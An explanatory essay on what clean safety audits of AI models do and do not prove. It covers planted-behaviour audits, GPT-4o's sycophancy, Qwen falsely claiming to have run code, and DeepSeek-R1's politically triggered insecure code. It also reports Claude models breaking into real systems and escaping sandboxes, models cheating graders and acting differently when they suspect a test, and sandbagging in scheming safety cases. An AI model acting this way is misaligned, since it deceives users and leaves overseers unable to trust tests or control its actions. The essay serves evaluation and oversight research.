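The answer depends heavily on which planted models the real one resembles:

| Success rate that the tester relies on | Sensitivity | Probability after one failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, document-trained models, milder training against confession | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Text completion, all 56 models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
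| Ordinary chat, all 56 models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average tool, demonstration-trained models, stricter training against confession | 22.2% | 8.0% |

A real audit also lacks a judge who knows the answer. AuditBench's investigator always makes ten guesses, even when it has found nothing, and the judge compares them with the known behaviour. Someone testing a real model has to check all ten, and the audit has found nothing only if none is confirmed. If these checks confirm a right guess 80% of the time, the sensitivity drops from 58% to 46%, and the probability that the model has the behaviour after a failed audit rises from 4.5% to 5.6%.

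Repeating the audit helps less than its average sensitivity of 58% suggests. If repeated audits were independent, five failures to find a hidden behaviour would lower the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 0.15%. But text completion mostly fails on models trained on demonstrations. If the behaviour is equally likely to come from documents or demonstrations, with average sensitivities of 84.6% and 31.4%, five failures lower the probability only to about 0.8%. Even this estimate is too low, because some behaviours within each group are much harder to find than others.

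False alarms can make a verdict worthless. Before fine-tuning, the UK blue team suspected all three harmless models but only one of the two that were underperforming. If those had been its true long-run rates, the team clearing a model would have been a reason to suspect it more. Five models are far too few to establish such rates, but a game can only reveal false alarms if it includes harmless models.

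Real behaviours could also be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, which may make their models easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually. The training can also damage a model in ways that make some tools look worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared 19 models with harmless planted quirks. One tool, which reads a model's likely next word from partway through its network, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

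An audit can also miss a natural behaviour because no test reproduces the situation that triggers it. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. None had included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. When Anthropic later built one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, running such an exercise twice would have had about a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour.

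## Released models and the claims developers make from tests

Anthropic built the exercise that exposed Claude Mythos 5 only after its models had broken into real systems. Other developers have also tested a model, found nothing wrong, and later learned about a behaviour from users or from outsiders who searched for it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It tried too hard to please users, and would validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. After watching early use for two days, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed review. Results on fixed question sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which OpenAI looked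 at ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version.

The A/B test didn't have the fault of the wiring firm's quiz, because its prompts came from real users and very probably included many that brought out the flattery. But the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so flattery counted as an improvement. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

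Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test seemed happy, and later called this the wrong decision. Suppose testers report such a feeling for half of the updates that have a serious fault and for a tenth of those that don't. One report would then raise the probability of a serious fault from 10% to 36%. The A/B result was no reason to lower that estimate, because a sycophantic model would also have done well in the test.

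The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early, partial explanation is that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Gemma's distress after repeated rejection

Users had noticed Google's Gemini models berating themselves when a task went badly, in one case before deleting a project. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested for this behaviour in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave each of nine models a problem, often an impossible number puzzle, and told it after each attempt that it was wrong. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 10 for frustration. An apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, and "Why is my brain struggling?" scores 5 or 6.

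The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average score of 1.5 on its first reply and 5.5 on its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. When the team used ordinary user requests instead of puzzles, no model reached 5 before the third turn, so a test made up of single questions would have missed the behaviour, however many questions it had.

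The team traced the difference between model families to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Base models aren't trained to chat, so the team had each model continue the opening of a reply. When the opening was calm, the finished Gemma expressed strong distress in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%. The finished versions of Qwen and OLMo, models from two other developers, never did. The comparison doesn't identify which part of the assistant training is responsible.

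Soligo and colleagues used preference training on only 280 pairs of answers to cut Gemma's strongly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. Signs of negative emotion in its activations fell too. But the researchers warn that in more capable models, training away the expression of distress might leave its cause in place. A clean result on their test would then be weaker evidence that the cause is absent than it was before the training.

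### Qwen's claims to have run code

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at the research group Transluce searched six open models for single messages that set off strange or harmful replies. One method uses a model's internals to evolve a prompt towards a chosen behaviour, and the other writes and tries prompts in bulk. They found more than 1,300 patterns. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B urged a user with heavy medical bills to commit suicide to save the family money.

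The search also found prompts that led this Qwen model to claim that it had run code when it could not run any. Kane and colleagues, who later used the case to try out limited-parameter fine-tuning, had not seen the behaviour with their own test prompts. Neither team gives a cause, and Chowdhury and colleagues say they also have no good explanation yet for the Russian answer or the suicide advice.

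Some of the patterns appear in only 1% of replies, even with the right prompt. At that rate, a tester needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The rates are also a poor guide to how often users meet these behaviours, because they apply to prompts that the search had selected for producing them.

A wide search also exposes grading mistakes. An early version of Transluce's grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, and the search was good at finding such mistakes. People had to check samples and tighten the grading rules over several rounds.

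Researchers at Anthropic see weaknesses in the two usual ways of testing a model. A fixed set of handwritten prompts misses rare failures because it is tiny compared with the number of queries a released model receives. Automated search finds failures, but often with prompts that no user is likely to write. The researchers propose searching for categories of query, described in ordinary language, instead of single prompts.

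Transluce's search failed to make Qwen lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. This is better evidence that Qwen lacks these behaviours than a fixed test that found neither, because the same search found other behaviours in the same model. But nobody has measured how reliably the search would find these two if Qwen had them.

### DeepSeek-R1's code and political subjects

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions. Some versions added a phrase about the customer that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". Five attempts at each combination produced 30,250 answers per model.

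Without an added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, and CrowdStrike judged it a very capable coding model. With the phrase about Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. In one example, R1 wrote a secure payment program, but when the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the program had severe flaws and wasn't valid code.

The figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the 19% comes from the single version with nothing added, chance alone would produce a rise this large in one or two of the 120 other versions. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and often a stronger effect in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. A second model graded the code, and it graded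 91% of a sample checked by a person correctly. Its mistakes could explain the difference only if they varied with the subject mentioned in the instructions.

This is a change in how often the behaviour occurs, whereas the triggers that researchers plant turn a behaviour on or off. Even a tester who had guessed the right phrase would need about 400 answers with it and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%.

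CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content also taught it to associate these names with something bad, an accidental case of emergent misalignment. Nobody has tested this guess by repeating the training. CrowdStrike found the effect because political bias was easy to suspect in a Chinese model, and a similar dependence on a less obvious subject could easily have escaped notice.

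### Models that suspect a test

Tests missed all four of these behaviours because the prompt, length or grading was wrong. A test that gets all three right can still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

Anthropic now measures this in its pre-release audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the rates below from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2.

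| Model | Conversations in which suspicion of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

If these readings are right, a tester can make a rough correction by leaving out the conversations in which the model suspected a test. A thousand conversations without misbehaviour would normally support a claim that the rate is below 0.3%. Leaving out 43% of them reduces the sample to 570 and raises the limit to about 0.5%. This correction works only if the model is no more suspicious of the important tests than of the others. If it recognises every sabotage scenario as a test, the remaining 570 conversations provide no evidence about sabotage.

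Anthropic doesn't publish a correction of this kind. cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour, and that its wording makes even the 43% figure hard to interpret.

One outside test suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards.) Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, and peralice thinks that it lies and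 exploits such graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its low score on the traps mostly reflects its ability to spot them. This is tentative because the work took only a couple of days, the comparison with the added line used a single task, and peralice later became less sure of the original interpretation.

Similar doubts apply to an Anthropic result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the model. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Later versions may be better behaved, better at noticing such tests, or both.

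Anthropic concedes that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It therefore draws on evidence from outside staged tests, such as monitoring during training and reviews of transcripts of its staff using the model. It also uses interpretability research and testing by outside organisations. It still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

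### How developers build an inability argument

A developer who can't be sure of a model's tendencies can fall back on an inability argument. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show where such an argument would fit. By *scheming* they mean that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They split the risk into three factors:

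$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

In an inability argument, a developer tries to show that the first or third factor is very small. Suppose a developer puts the factors at 1%, 10% and 10%, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If the developer is wrong about the first factor and the model can scheme after all, the risk is 1 in 100. The team thinks research on the middle factor is too immature to support the main argument. It also warns that actual numbers would very likely be badly calibrated for now, and uses the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

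The argument that a model can't scheme depends partly on the model knowing too little about its own situation. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the leading models were close to being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires. The argument is weak today for a model that often recognises tests and acts on that knowledge, which leaves its developer to argue that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. But the first example of a threat that Balesni and colleagues give is a model that deliberately underperforms on hacking tests, so that its developer rates the risk as medium when it is very high. A developer who relies on low scores therefore has to show that the model wasn't holding back, for instance by fine-tuning it on correct solutions.

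Following the steps that Clymer and colleagues set out, the developer names a threat, tests the model on safe proxy tasks and compares its best score with a threshold. Let $S$ be the best score obtained, $G$ the further gain that better elicitation would have produced, $D$ the improvement that users could achieve before the next test, and $T$ the score at which the model would become dangerous. The argument holds if

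$$S + G + D < T$$

The safety margin, $T - S$, is the score at which danger starts minus the model's score. It must be larger than $G + D$, the hidden gain plus any later improvement. If the model scores 30 and the danger starts at 60, the margin is 30 points. A hidden gain of 15 and a later improvement of 10 would fit within that margin, but the 66-point jump that Barnett and Thiergart cite would exceed it.

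Only $S$ is a measurement. The developer has to estimate $G$ and $D$, and $T$ depends on how closely success at the proxy tasks matches the ability to do harm.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how far current practice is from this scheme. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a threshold called CB-2. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the corresponding decision about Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the risk that a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons.

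The main proxy tasks were trials in which people had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders then scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes the results.

| Result | Points towards |
|---|---|
| 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model | Substantial help |
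| Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 | Substantial and growing help |
| No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Below the threshold |
| The model cited barely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes | Below the threshold |

The elicitation was incomplete. Teams had significant practical problems, which the card attributes partly to the software and tools around the model and not necessarily to the model itself. Some of the low scores may therefore be spurious failures, which testers would have to eliminate to meet the strict standard Goemans and colleagues describe. A weapons programme would also have more than 16 hours. Trials like these are expensive to repeat, and MCNAIR draws attention to how much the decision depends on them. The newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of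 dated from May 2026.

The threshold is the weakest part. The definition of CB-2 is qualitative, so it gives no number to compare with the feasibility score of 3. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed CB-2, because the improvement over earlier models is modest, but he can't say what higher score would have triggered the threshold. He expects a sudden improvement at some point, when someone works out how to get round these models' failures, and he isn't convinced that this method would catch it in advance. In terms of the inequality, he thinks $S$ is low enough today but doubts that anyone can estimate $G$ and $D$. Anthropic partly shares this worry. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

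Outsiders can challenge a threshold more easily when it has a number. Another of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI progress, and Anthropic wrote that it believed internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not done so. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated the acceleration for a later internal model at 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28. The result was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repetitions of the calculation. Mowshowitz, who considers the two models close in ability, concludes that nobody could confidently put the figure below 2. By his account, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing the day after the release that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Its policy covers both observed and expected acceleration. Outsiders could not challenge the CB-2 claim in the same way, because the card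 gives no figure to compare with an estimate.

### Absence, or lack of evidence

Developers word their conclusions in several ways, and the wordings don't all make the same claim.

| Wording | Subject | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | Models in the August 2026 risk report | Probable absence |
| "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Inability |
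| "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty" | The same judgment | Inability, with doubt |
| "have not found evidence of" | A critical way round Mythos 5.1's safeguards | Lack of evidence |
| "shows no new concerning alignment properties" | Claude Opus 5 | Absence, if taken literally |

The second, third and fourth come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, and the last from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. None of them has an error rate, so none certifies absence. The wording about Opus 5 is the easiest to misread, because "shows" could mean that the model has no such properties or that none appeared in the tests. The tests can support only the second meaning.

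Other people also drop qualifications when they repeat a conclusion. Anthropic expressed uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 could give help at the CB-2 level, but MCNAIR reported that Anthropic had concluded the model was "unable" to do so.

The risk report divides the case against misalignment into numbered claims, each with its own likelihood. The claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the results of the alignment tests is one of four supports for the broader claim. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepted in the card for Mythos 5.2 that the model's greater abilities had weakened this support, but argued that the other evidence was enough to sustain the conclusion. This is a sensible way to handle a test that has become less sensitive, provided that the other supports don't fail for the same reason. Mowshowitz worries that a developer who updates an old argument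 at every release may explain away a series of small changes and keep the argument after it has stopped being believable.

### Why a release decision needs adequate evidence and not proof

Developers can fairly reply that nobody can prove that a model with billions of weights lacks a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, and that a rule requiring such proof would forbid every release, even of a harmless model. Balesni and colleagues ask a safety case to show only that an unacceptable outcome is unlikely. Deciding whether to release a model means comparing risks and benefits, and a test is useful if it can change that decision.

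The comparison can be made explicit. If a release brings a benefit $B$ when the feared behaviour is absent, and a net loss $H$ when it is present, releasing is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of the behaviour satisfies

$$pH < (1-p)B$$

If the loss would be 20 times the benefit, the developer should release the model if $p$ is below about 4.8%. An audit that finds nothing with the best black-box tool in AuditBench lowers $p$ from 10% to about 4.5%, just below that threshold. If the loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, $p$ has to be below 1 in 10,000, and no blind audit has come close to supporting that. The same clean result can therefore justify releasing a chatbot that might flatter people but not a model that might help someone make a new pathogen.

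The decision to release a model doesn't have to depend on tests alone, because other protections can reduce the harm if the tests are wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets Fable, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-2, a would-be weapon maker still has to get past the safeguards or the application process. Balesni and colleagues propose a similar argument for a model that schemes, in which controls around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to subvert them.

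The defence doesn't excuse relying on a test that couldn't have detected the problem, as OpenAI did with its A/B test. It also works only if the developer decided beforehand how much evidence would be enough. Without a stated threshold, an outsider can't distinguish a developer who weighed the evidence from one who would have released the model whatever the trials showed.

A developer who publishes a model's weights also needs stronger evidence beforehand than one who can withdraw the model, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but DeepSeek can't recall the copies of R1 that people have downloaded. The same is true of Google's open-weight models and Alibaba's Qwen.
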